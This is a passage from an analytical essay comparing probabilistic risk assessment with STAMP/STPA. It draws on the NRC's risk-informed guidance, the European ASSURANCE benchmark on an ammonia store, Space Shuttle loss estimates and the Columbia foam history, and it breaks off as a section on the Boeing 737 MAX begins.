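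Vesely and colleagues also say that a plant's own failure data implicitly include the effects of its management, even though PRAs seldom model management explicitly. Such data can reflect the average condition of each safeguard but, as the Bhopal figures showed, not the chance that managers neglect several safeguards at once.

Youngblood, of Idaho National Laboratory, and Dezfuli, of NASA, support PRA but take the problem of assumptions more seriously. They write that failure data are not constants of nature, and that anyone who puts a small failure probability into an analysis is claiming an engineering accomplishment. Somebody then has to build and maintain the equipment well enough to make the claim true. They recommend reversing the analysis, so that engineers start from a tolerable level of risk, work out how reliable each part must be to meet it, and then ask whether they can achieve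 and confirm that reliability.

Suppose the pressure vessel's owner will tolerate one explosion in a million years. If overpressure occurs every ten years, the valves can fail together at most once in 100,000 demands. If the beta factor stays at 10%, each valve can stick at most once in 10,000 demands. Testers would need roughly 30,000 demands without a failure to be 95% confident of that. An owner who saw this figure would probably stop trusting the target and look for a different design.

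When a PRA is used this way, its inputs become requirements that someone has to keep enforcing, much like safety constraints in STAMP. The main difference is that each PRA requirement includes a number.

Youngblood and Dezfuli also deny that a PRA describes a system's risk, even after engineers have fixed the early faults. A PRA can't list faults that nobody has thought of, and fixing one fault may introduce another. They treat the PRA's result as a rough upper limit on the reliability a mature system could reach.

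### What Apostolakis defends and what he concedes

Apostolakis was a professor at MIT, like Leveson, and had served on the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. He defends PRA mainly by citing what analysts discovered with it. The *Reactor Safety Study* put the frequency of severe core damage at about one event in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, much higher than nuclear engineers had expected. Its analysts also found that radioactivity could bypass the containment building by a significant path that traditional methods had missed. In this case at least, quantification made people less confident, whereas Leveson fears it will make them more confident.

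His clearest example is a chemical weapons incinerator at Tooele, Utah. Analysts assessed its risks during construction and found that the largest risk to workers came from vapours of the chemical agent, which could build up and ignite in an airlock that fed a furnace. Before anyone was hurt, the engineers added a vent to the airlock and the operators limited how long any item could stay inside. Leveson prefers fixing flaws to measuring them, but at Tooele measuring the risks helped the engineers see which flaw to fix. An STPA team might have found the same flaw, but nobody ran that comparison.

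Apostolakis then lists what PRA handles badly or not at all:

- mistakes by operators during an accident, especially actions that make it worse;
- failures of digital software;
- safety culture, which he doubts PRA will include for a very long time, if ever;
- errors in design and manufacturing.

Leveson would agree with most of this list. Apostolakis even credits risk analysts with not rushing to assign failure rates to software on dubious assumptions. He differs from her mostly in what he concludes. He would leave these causes to traditional methods, such as extensive testing and the use of different software in parallel systems, and keep PRA for the rest. He is also less worried than she is about design errors, citing an NRC study in which only 1% of the design violations that nuclear plants reported in 1998 had some safety significance. But that figure covers only violations that had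 been found, and the share might be different among those still undetected.

Critics ask why anyone should bother with highly uncertain results. Apostolakis replies that the uncertainty exists whether or not analysts study it. Someone has to decide anyway, and he thinks they will decide better with numbers that independent experts have reviewed. He believes nobody should use an assessment that hasn't been peer reviewed.

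This relies heavily on the reviewers. Epstein, a practitioner, writes in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* that nuclear plant models have grown too large for anyone to review, and that their numerical results are "highly suspect". He still values PRA, because people learn about a plant by trying to measure its risk. Alexander and his co-authors at the University of York add that defences like Apostolakis's depend on telling good assessments from bad ones, which they call a black art. If reviewers can't do this reliably, attributing all the failures to bad PRAs doesn't help a regulator much.

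### PRA as one input to a decision

Apostolakis describes three phases in how an industry comes to use PRA. Engineers are sceptical at first. Then they begin to act on bad news, such as a failure mode nobody had identified. Much later, they may use good news to relax requirements that seem to add little safety. The US nuclear industry took about 25 years to reach the last phase, which he dates to the first version of Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998.

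A gap in the analysis does much more harm in the last phase, when analysts argue that a safeguard is unnecessary. If they have overlooked a fault, the owner may remove the only safeguard that would have prevented an accident. Overlooking the same fault while searching for hazards leaves the plant no worse off than before.

The NRC therefore surrounds the calculation with other conditions. The guide covers plant owners who want to change the design or operating terms on which their licence rests. A change should meet five principles:

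1. It complies with current regulations, unless the owner is openly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, meaning successive layers of protection that do not all depend on one another.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins, so that equipment can withstand more than engineers expect it to face.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
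5. The owner monitors the effects afterwards.

PRA supplies the numbers mainly for the fourth principle. The NRC could have allowed any increase in risk that still left the public adequately protected, but it chose a stricter limit, citing uncertainties and the safety problems that continue to emerge even in a mature industry.

The NRC argues for defence in depth because some failure mechanisms are unforeseen and so appear in neither the PRA nor the traditional engineering analysis, which is the gap Leveson complains about. Owners therefore may not rely on PRA results alone to show that the layers of defence remain balanced. They must also check by other means whether a change has introduced a new common cause of failure, even if their PRA already models some common causes.

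*Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* (Wortman and Kee, 2022) gives an example from the South Texas Project nuclear plant, where an electrical fault shut down a reactor in December 1995. Three of the 57 control rods stopped less than three inches short of full insertion, although the rods had passed their test after the last refuelling. Engineers traced the problem to a new design of fuel assembly that was becoming prone to buckling after exposure to radiation. Nobody had known this could be a problem in that type of reactor. The rods still did their job because the designers had allowed enough margin.

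Wortman and Kee conclude that nobody can quantify the probability of a failure mode before someone discovers it, and that quantitative analysis therefore always gives optimistic results. The "always" is too strong, because analysts sometimes overestimate the failures they do list. Nobody could have given a probability for this particular kind of buckling, but engineers could have estimated how often new fuel designs have unforeseen problems, as Youngblood and Dezfuli do for new rockets. Such an estimate would help to decide how much margin to require. It would have to come from the history of other designs, because a fault tree of the new design would not include a problem nobody had foreseen.

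The NRC is still extending its use of PRA. In 2026 it reissued a trial guide on what makes a PRA acceptable for reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant, most of which have much less operating history. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, another guide took effect in June 2026 and gives owners a risk-informed alternative to the standard criteria for evaluating changes to their plants. Both uses make the question about undiscovered faults more important.

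### Aven on the strength of knowledge

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, defends probability on different grounds. Vesely and colleagues write about being confident that a probability lies within a range, as though it had a true value that better data would reveal. Aven, like Kaplan and Garrick, treats a probability as a degree of belief that expresses what the analyst knows. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) contrast probability with an object's length, which is a property of the physical world.

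On this view an analyst can always assign a probability, even to a wiring error or a software flaw. Aven stresses more than Kaplan and Garrick did that the resulting number hides how much the analyst knew.

For example, one analyst may give a valve a 0.01 chance of sticking because it stuck 10 times in 1,000 tests. Another may give a new control program a 0.01 chance of shutting the vent at the wrong moment because that seems about right. One more test would barely change the first estimate, but an afternoon with the program's code could change the second a hundredfold. Aven therefore wants analysts to report the strength of their knowledge alongside each probability. They might rate it as weak where data are scarce, the assumptions are crude or the experts disagree. Flage and Aven argue in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* that a risk analysis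 should give decision-makers a broad and balanced picture, and they criticise the common habit of treating uncertainty as uncertainty about the calculated probabilities.

This answers part of Leveson's objection, since a manager who reads "0.01, weak knowledge" is less likely to become overconfident. But the manager must still decide whether that is worse than "0.02, strong knowledge", and there is no agreed way to weigh probability against strength of knowledge. Aven and Zio (2011) discuss formal alternatives to a single probability, such as possibility theory. Youngblood and Dezfuli describe a simpler approach, in which analysts try every starting belief that seems reasonable and see whether the decision changes. If experts put the chance of a miswired indicator anywhere from 1% to 20%, and rewiring is worth its cost at any chance above 0.1%, they can order the rewiring without settling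 their disagreement. If rewiring were worth its cost only above 5%, they would need to inspect the wiring first.

In *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems*, Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016) also assessed STAMP itself, along with FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method), another method for studying systems of people and machines. They concluded that both may reduce surprises by improving people's understanding of the system and its risks, but that analysts need to add other approaches to support decisions about risk adequately. They based this on a conceptual analysis of what the methods provide and did not count the surprises that STAMP prevented.

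Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, makes a similar point about Leveson's dispute with the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. Hollnagel proposed an approach called Safety-II and contrasted it with Safety-I, his name for what engineers do now. Leveson answered that Safety-I barely resembles real engineering practice, and called her own approach Safety-III. Aven observes that the literature on all three contains little about risk, although people need the concept to judge which approach suits a given system. He wants safety science and risk science to merge more closely.

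An STPA team could supply the scenarios, and a risk analyst could give each one a probability and rate the strength of the knowledge behind it. The ratings would probably be lowest for the software and management scenarios, so the ranking of scenarios would be least reliable for the causes that worry Leveson most.

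## European benchmark exercises on whether risk teams agree

In a benchmark exercise, several teams assess the same plant separately and then compare their answers. This tests whether a method is repeatable, which it must be before it can be accurate. If two answers differ by a factor of a thousand, at least one team is badly wrong. Teams that agree could still be wrong in the same way, as everyone at Moerdijk was about ethylbenzene. The two evaluations that Leveson cites against PRA, one from the 1980s and one from 2002, are both European exercises of this kind.

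### The reactor exercises of the 1980s

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) organised the earlier exercises. Poucet's *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (1991) summarises four of them, on system reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and accident sequences. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes the second, in which ten teams worked on the same set of problems about the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in West Germany.

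In the exercise on system reliability, which Aniello Amendola reported in 1986, each team gave an error range for its own estimate. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) recall in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that these ranges were much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

Suppose one team puts a failure probability at 0.01 and another at 0.0005, and each allows for an error of a factor of three. The first team's range goes down to about 0.003 and the second's goes up to 0.0015, so the ranges don't overlap. Vesely and colleagues had answered Crawford that a good PRA reports a range instead of a single value. Amendola's result suggests that a manager who sees only one team's range will still be too confident.

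### Seven teams at an ammonia store

The 2002 evaluation is the EU-funded ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Its seven teams came from government bodies, research institutes, a consultancy and a university. Two were British, and the others came from France, Greece, the Netherlands, Italy and Finland. The JRC and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory compared the teams' results.

The plant stored ammonia for a fertilizer factory. It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes at -33°C, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents, could join the same site visit, and saw the answers to each other's questions. They agreed on eleven accidents for every team to assess, such as the rupture of a particular pipe. The organisers left detailed analysis of human and managerial factors out of the project,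 so the teams disagreed mostly about pipes, tanks and loading arms, the kind of equipment PRA should be best suited to analysing.

Six teams calculated frequencies. The highest estimate was 20,000 times the lowest for the rupture of a 10-inch pipe, and about 25,000 times the lowest for a broken connection between a truck and its unloading arm.

Much of this disagreement came from assumptions that had little to do with probability. One team assumed that 100 metres of the 10-inch pipe were in use for 20 hours a year, and estimated two ruptures in 100 million years. Another assumed that 800 metres were in use all year, and estimated seven in 100,000 years. Both used a failure rate of roughly one in ten million per metre per year. The second team assumed eight times the length and 438 times the hours, which accounts for practically all of the 3,500-fold difference between the estimates.

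Lauridsen and colleagues attributed some of these differences to the exercise itself, because the teams had little contact with the plant's staff. They therefore gave all the teams the same pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and asked them to calculate again.

| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | After fixing common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
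| Rupture of 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically one to two powers of ten, except for the truck's unloading arm, but their figures show wider disagreement. The final spread was below a hundredfold for seven of the eleven accidents, but ranged from about 250-fold to 14,000-fold for the other four, and the spread for the truck's tank grew. The teams were still using different databases, taking different numbers from the same database, and counting different causes of failure.

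The estimates for the truck's unloading arm show why agreement is a poor guide to truth. One team divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Generic failure data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the figures for the other three, and those guesses dominated its result. Without that team's high estimate, the spread would have been only fortyfold. But the team had explicitly considered a truck driving off while still connected, and the exercise cannot show whether its estimate was further from the truth than the others.

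### Rankings and safety distances

The second round supports the claim by Vesely and colleagues that rankings are more trustworthy than totals. At first, four of the six teams ranked an accident at the ship's unloading arm as the most likely, while the other two ranked it fourth and seventh. Once the teams shared the basic inputs, all six ranked it first, although their estimates of its frequency still differed by a factor of 615. Every team would then have given the same advice to a manager who could afford to improve only one item, at least if the accidents were equally harmful.

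The seventh team used no frequencies. It counted how many independent faults would have to occur before each accident, and its ranking nearly reversed the order. It put the ship's unloading arm among the least likely accidents and the bursting of a truck's tank among the most likely. The other six teams all ranked the truck's tank last or second to last. Lauridsen and colleagues blame the method for counting barriers without judging how good they are. If two independent barriers each fail one time in ten, both will fail together one time in a hundred, so a single barrier that fails one time in a thousand is better than the pair.

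The teams also disagreed about consequences. If a ship's tank ruptured, their estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because their assumptions about how much of the ammonia would evaporate from the water ranged from 8% to 60%. For the refrigerated tank, they didn't agree on what "catastrophic rupture" meant. Some imagined the whole tank vanishing at once, others imagined a broken inner tank whose contents stayed inside the concrete wall, and one imagined a hole in 40% of the roof.

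Only some of these differences carried through to the final answer. Dutch planners used a limit of one in a million per year for the chance that a new plant kills someone who stays in one place all day. Five teams produced comparable estimates of how far from the plant that limit would lie. Their average distances ran from 820 to 1,676 metres, only a twofold range, probably because the risk falls quickly with distance. At the limit of one in 100,000 for existing plants, however, the range was 125 to 1,310 metres, which could decide whether a whole neighbourhood falls within the limit.

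### A method that is valuable but unproven

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, use such exercises to test claims made for quantitative risk assessment. They report that teams' estimates of the likelihood of public deaths from a gas release often differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and sometimes by a factor of a million. These estimates were for chemical plants, so they are weak evidence about the reactor exercises.

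They separate three claims. The strongest is that the estimate of total risk is accurate enough for correct decisions, which they reject because the teams' results are not repeatable. The second is that the numbers improve safety more than a similar analysis without numbers would, which they find plausible but untested. The weakest is that the method does some good, which they accept but consider a poor defence of something so expensive. They believe that risk assessment, done well, probably helps people design safer systems, but say that nobody can show this, partly because years without accidents are weak evidence about very rare ones.

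Their rejection of the first claim is too broad because, as they explain, how accurate an estimate must be depends on how far it is from the limit. If the limit is one dangerous fault in a million hours and the estimate is 0.8, an error of more than a quarter could reverse the decision. But an estimate a thousand times below the limit could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing the decision. In ASSURANCE, the teams' estimates of how many people one accident might affect, at a frequency of once in 100,000 years, ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch criterion allowed 10, so every team would have found the risk too high. This was an easy case because the organisers had invented a dense population near the plant.

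Rae and colleagues also offer regulators a way to tell good assessments from bad ones. Their maturity model sorts the possible flaws in an assessment into levels, and an assessment cannot reach a level until it is free of every flaw in the levels below:

1. **Unrepeatable.** The record is too incomplete for a reviewer to reconstruct what the analysts did. They may not have stated the scope, for example, or identified their sources.
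2. **Invalid.** The flaws introduce far more uncertainty than the analysts were trying to measure.
3. **Valid but inaccurate.** The flaws distort the result but are unlikely to dominate it.
4. At the fourth level, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the underlying data and science.

The second level contains much of Leveson's case against PRA. Its flaws include ignoring software or organisational failures without excluding them from the scope, assuming that the system's designed behaviour is safe, and making invalid assumptions about whether anyone can detect a problem. The assessment involving the Air Force's misleading valve light has the last of these flaws. A reviewer using the model would therefore classify it as invalid, but only if they knew how the light worked. Rae and colleagues call the model a hypothesis that itself needs evaluation. One obvious test would be whether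 two reviewers put the same assessment at the same level.

### An explosion outside the risk contours

Benchmark exercises measure how much risk teams disagree about accidents on a shared list. In *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer*, Miller (2022) describes an accident that his models had left out. He was the lead safety engineer for 20 offshore installations and an onshore plant that handled large quantities of flammable gas and liquid. The plant had run for 30 years without a serious fire or explosion when its water treatment building blew up, though nobody died.

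The building was supposed to contain only water and a biological treatment. A failure in an upstream separator vessel had let liquid hydrocarbons into the water, and they released gas inside the building. The electrical equipment there was not explosion-proof, and a heater ignited the gas. The building stood outside the risk contours, the lines on a site plan that mark how far a given level of risk extends.

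Miller came to see the quantitative assessment as a root cause because it had directed attention to the areas with the most equipment. This is a plausible and more specific version of Leveson's worry about overconfidence. But his account doesn't show that engineers without a risk model would have checked the water building, which most people would have considered the safest on the site.

He also concluded that quantitative assessment had never taught him anything he didn't already know. Apostolakis's example of the Tooele incinerator, where analysts found the danger in the airlock, shows that others have learned from it. Citing ASSURANCE and a later JRC study, Miller calls the models "effectively random number generators" over a range of four powers of ten. This fits some of the individual accident frequencies in ASSURANCE, but not the twofold range in the distance for new plants or the six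 teams' agreement about the ship's unloading arm.

### The same test for STPA

STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so the equivalent test is whether two teams using it find the same scenarios. ASSURANCE provides some indirect evidence from other methods. Before calculating anything, its teams searched for hazards with several techniques, including HAZOP, in which a team asks how each part of a process might deviate from its intended behaviour. Their scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team found the most important hazardous events. Lauridsen and colleagues caution that this result would be misleading for accident prevention, because the techniques differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and ways to prevent them.

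In a controlled experiment at the University of Stuttgart, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees, and failure modes and effects analysis, which works upwards from the failure of each part. The students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements than the other two methods but took these beginners longer. The students found all three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner have built software for STPA and published with Leveson, so an independent replication would be useful.

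The result is evidence that STPA helps people find more, which matters because the method is meant to uncover overlooked causes. It doesn't show whether two STPA teams would find the same things, or whether the extra requirements would prevent accidents. Rae and colleagues point to a related measure for hazard analysis, the number of distinct causal chains it uncovers, but an analysis can uncover many chains and still miss the one that matters.

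The overlap between two teams' lists could be used to estimate how many scenarios both missed. Suppose two STPA teams study the same plant separately and each finds 40 scenarios, 20 of which are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it may have found about half of all there are, which would make the total about 80. The teams listed 60 between them, which leaves about 20 that neither found. If only ten scenarios overlapped, the same reasoning would give a total of 160, with 90 missing from both lists.

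This estimate assumes that the teams' blind spots are independent, and it will be too low if the teams tend to miss the same things. Two teams that both believed the Moerdijk catalyst was inert might have produced nearly identical lists that both omitted the reaction. A better check would be to keep the lists and compare them with what later goes wrong at the plant. Accidents are too rare for this to work quickly, but near misses are more common. The comparison would work equally well for the scenarios in a PRA.

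## Space Shuttle risk estimates and organisational causes

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights killed the whole crew. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986 after hot gas leaked past a rubber seal (an O-ring) in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003 because insulating foam from the external fuel tank had made a hole in its left wing during launch. Estimates of the chance of such a loss ranged from 1 in 12 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the actual rate was 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68.

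### Estimates before and after Challenger

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on Challenger, described a disagreement within NASA over the chance of losing a Shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

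The managers' figure came from expert opinion rather than a proper PRA. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) recounts that NASA told the analysts on some small early studies to use its experts' opinions as data. Those experts put booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis. NASA had turned away from quantified risk during the Apollo programme, when analysts used deliberately pessimistic failure rates and got alarming results that the flights contradicted.

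The history of other rockets suggested a much higher risk. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. Since each Shuttle had two boosters, a failure rate of 1 in 100 per booster would mean a booster failure in about 1 in 50 flights.

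Feynman also estimated the risk from engine faults that nobody had found yet. The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a flight, so his guess implies a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per flight. This crude estimate gives Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category a value based on evidence.

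After Challenger, NASA began to commission fuller assessments. One, done to support the launch of the plutonium-carrying Galileo spacecraft, covered only the ascent. In 1995 consultants first attempted a PRA of the whole mission. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) also lists a limited study from 1998. NASA's own results for 2006 and 2009 appear in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues).

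The last column below shows how likely exactly two losses in 135 flights would have been if each estimate had been correct for every flight.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | about one in a million |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | 1 in 100 | 24% |
| Galileo study (ascent only) | 1 in 78 | 27% |
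| 1995 PRA | 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 | 27% to 10% |
| 1998 limited study | 1 in 234 | 9% |
| 2006 PRA | 1 in 67 | 27% |
| 2009 PRA | 1 in 85 | 26% |

### What two losses can confirm

Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about 1 in 67, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 in 500 to 1 in 20. This rules out the managers' figure but gives little basis for choosing among the other estimates, because the record is only three times as likely under the best-fitting one as under the worst. NASA would have needed about 10,000 flights to distinguish 1 in 67 from 1 in 85 with reasonable confidence.

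Hamlin and colleagues write that their estimate of 1 in 85 "highly agrees" with the flight history, which then stood at two losses in 129 flights. This agreement is weak support for the model, because an estimate several times higher or lower would also have agreed, and the analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model. Their estimate also describes the Shuttle after NASA had dealt with the causes of those accidents, whereas the flight history includes earlier flights.

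A total risk estimate can also look right when the model omits a major risk. The range from the 1995 PRA seemed consistent with the Shuttle's record at the time, but its analysts had left out micrometeoroids that penetrated anything other than the tiles. By 2009, micrometeoroid and orbital debris strikes were the largest item in NASA's assessment, at 31% of the calculated risk.

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's model and what the agency had learned from 30 years of flights to estimate the risk of earlier versions of the Shuttle. She put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12 and found that it barely fell over the first 25 flights. It fell significantly only after the two accidents had made the main dangers obvious.

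The risk could also rise. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%. Then, to comply with a workplace safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam. More debris struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%. An analyst relying on the record of earlier tanks would have missed this increase. Leveson's example of an oil platform built from cheaper steel illustrates the same problem.

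The flight record can't confirm these retrospective figures either. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights is 26% if the risk per flight is 1 in 12, and 20% if it is 1 in 100. The case for the higher figure therefore depends almost entirely on engineers' understanding of what could have gone wrong.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the real risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown at the time. If the real risk was still near 1 in 12, that PRA would have given about 1 in 60. That estimate would have missed most of the risk, as Leveson would expect, but it would have been more than 1,600 times the managers' figure. A manager who believed it would have expected to lose a Shuttle within a few dozen flights.

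### The tile study

Around 1990, NASA commissioned a study of the tiles that protect the orbiter from heat on re-entry. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1994), in *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for the tiles in each zone:

- that a tile comes off, because of debris or a poor bond;
- that its neighbours then come off too;
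- that heat burns through the skin under the gap;
- that the orbiter loses a critical system as a result.

A tile that seldom comes off can therefore pose more risk than one that often does, if it covers something vital. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that the black tiles on the orbiter's underside accounted for about 10% of the total risk of losing a Shuttle, and that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the tile risk. An average tile in that critical group was about 32 times as dangerous as an average tile elsewhere. The study recommended setting inspection priorities by risk, so that technicians with limited time before a flight would start with the riskiest tiles.

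The study also linked problems with the tiles to how NASA managed its work. Only two tiles had come off in flight by then. One had a weak bond, which is a matter of workmanship and inspection. Debris, probably insulation from the external tank, had hit the other. The Marshall Space Flight Center managed the tank and the Kennedy Space Center managed the tiles, so the people who could reduce the debris were not the people who dealt with the damage. Paté-Cornell and Dillon described the two systems as still under separate management in 2001, two years before Columbia was lost.

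Fischbeck warned NASA about debris in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003). A 1979 report for Maxime Faget, one of the Shuttle's designers, had already raised the danger of foam coming off the tank. Fischbeck told the newspaper he hadn't known about that report when he did his own study.

The tile study did not predict the accident. The foam that destroyed Columbia broke a reinforced carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, not a tile. It also struck after launch, so no inspection on the ground could have found the damage. Following the tile ranking would not have saved the crew, but acting on the connection between the tank and the heat shield might have, and an engineer could understand that connection without any of the probabilities.

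### How foam became a maintenance problem

NASA originally required that no debris come off the critical part of the tank. On the first Shuttle flight, debris caused enough damage that technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights with available images. As Shuttles kept landing safely, engineers and managers came to regard foam damage as a repair job between flights instead of a threat to the crew.

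The largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where the tank attaches to the orbiter. In October 2002, a piece came off the ramp and hit a booster. Managers rejected a recommendation to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have obliged them to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. They asked the tank's engineers to report on the cause by 5 December, although the next Shuttle was due to fly on 10 November. They then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight as well. The Board links the decision to keep flying to pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station on time.

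A simple calculation would have shown that the safe landings were weak evidence that foam loss was harmless. Excluding Columbia's last flight, the ramp had shed foam on six of the 71 flights with good enough images. If each foam loss had a one-in-six chance of destroying the Shuttle, six in a row would still be harmless about a third of the time. Foam from this ramp would then destroy a Shuttle about once in 70 flights. The true risk could have been much lower, but managers could not rule out a risk this high from the flight record. NASA had also noticed only four of the six foam losses when they happened.

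Officials had reasoned in much the same way before Challenger. Hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius on an earlier flight, and in a test the ring failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the ring's designers had never meant it to erode, so any erosion was a warning. He compared relying on earlier successful flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, Kaplan later showed that a Bayesian analysis of near misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher chance of failure than NASA believed.

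The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It blamed years of tight budgets, schedule pressure, reliance on past success, and barriers that kept safety information and dissenting opinions from reaching the people in charge. During the flight, managers decided that the foam strike was only a maintenance problem long before anyone had analysed it, and they refused to request pictures of the wing. Safety staff had often accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support, even when better tools were available.

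STAMP describes this history well. NASA had a written safety constraint, photographs showed that the tank was violating it, and managers still had a process model in which foam was harmless. Leveson attributes the Columbia accident to a gradual weakening of safety controls. The Board recommended putting an independent technical authority, with no schedule or budget responsibilities, in charge of NASA's safety requirements. Leveson and her colleagues at MIT later used STPA to look for ways the authority NASA set up might itself weaken.

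The tile study shows that analysts can quantify some effects of management, such as poor bonds and debris, once those effects appear in the hardware. It did not estimate the chance that managers would postpone an investigation and keep flying. There is little sign that better estimates changed NASA's behaviour on foam. PRAs appeared throughout the 1990s, but according to Hamlin the large reductions in risk followed the accidents. As at Bhopal, an STPA report would also have helped only if managers had acted on it.

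### Attempts to quantify management

Some organisational differences show up in failure rates. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cites the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch and has no stake in their cost or schedule. Expendable rockets launched under this system failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The rockets and budgets presumably differed too, so the checks may not explain the whole gap, but a fivefold difference is worth including in a risk estimate.

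Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin to the calculated risk to cover unknown and underestimated risks. For a new system like the early Shuttle, built under time pressure by a hierarchical organisation that ranked cost or schedule at least equal to safety, they would add about four times the calculated risk. If management had put safety first and listened more widely, they would add only about twice the calculated risk. A PRA result of 1 in 500 would become 1 in 100 with the fourfold margin and about 1 in 170 with the twofold one. The fourfold margin comes from the retrospective Shuttle estimates, but the twofold one is a judgement about a better-run Shuttle programme that never existed, so nobody can check it against flights.

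Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, attribute much of the optimism in past Shuttle PRAs to the omission of human causes. They considered STPA for their assessment but found it too unwieldy for a whole launch system, and they rejected Leveson's doubt that anyone can quantify future human actions. They instead sorted the root causes of more than fifty past failures and other incidents into a dozen categories, such as inadequate testing. Experts score a new programme on each category, and the method converts the scores into a probability of failure.

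They tried the method on the Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage and estimated a failure rate of 4.46%, against an actual rate of 6.67%. They call this reasonable agreement. But 6.67% is what one failure in 15 flights would give, and with so few flights the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 32%. The scores for individual causes also differed significantly from what had actually gone wrong, so the total may have been close partly by luck. The scores might still help a manager see where a programme is weak, which is the method's other purpose.

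Zahra Mohaghegh's hybrid model of 2009 connects management to the hardware more directly by joining a simulation of how an organisation changes over time to the fault trees and event trees of an ordinary PRA. A budget cut, for example, can gradually make maintenance worse and raise several failure probabilities together. The model could represent the shared cause behind the outages at Bhopal. An analyst still has to estimate how strongly the budget affects maintenance. For airlines, that estimate might come from the records of many companies, but there was only one Shuttle programme.

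## The Boeing 737 MAX and human error probabilities

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found during design that these engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down. On two flights, MCAS acted on a false sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

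Boeing had considered this hazard in its safety assessment and assumed that pilots would deal with it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), using the preliminary accident reports.

### The response Boeing assumed

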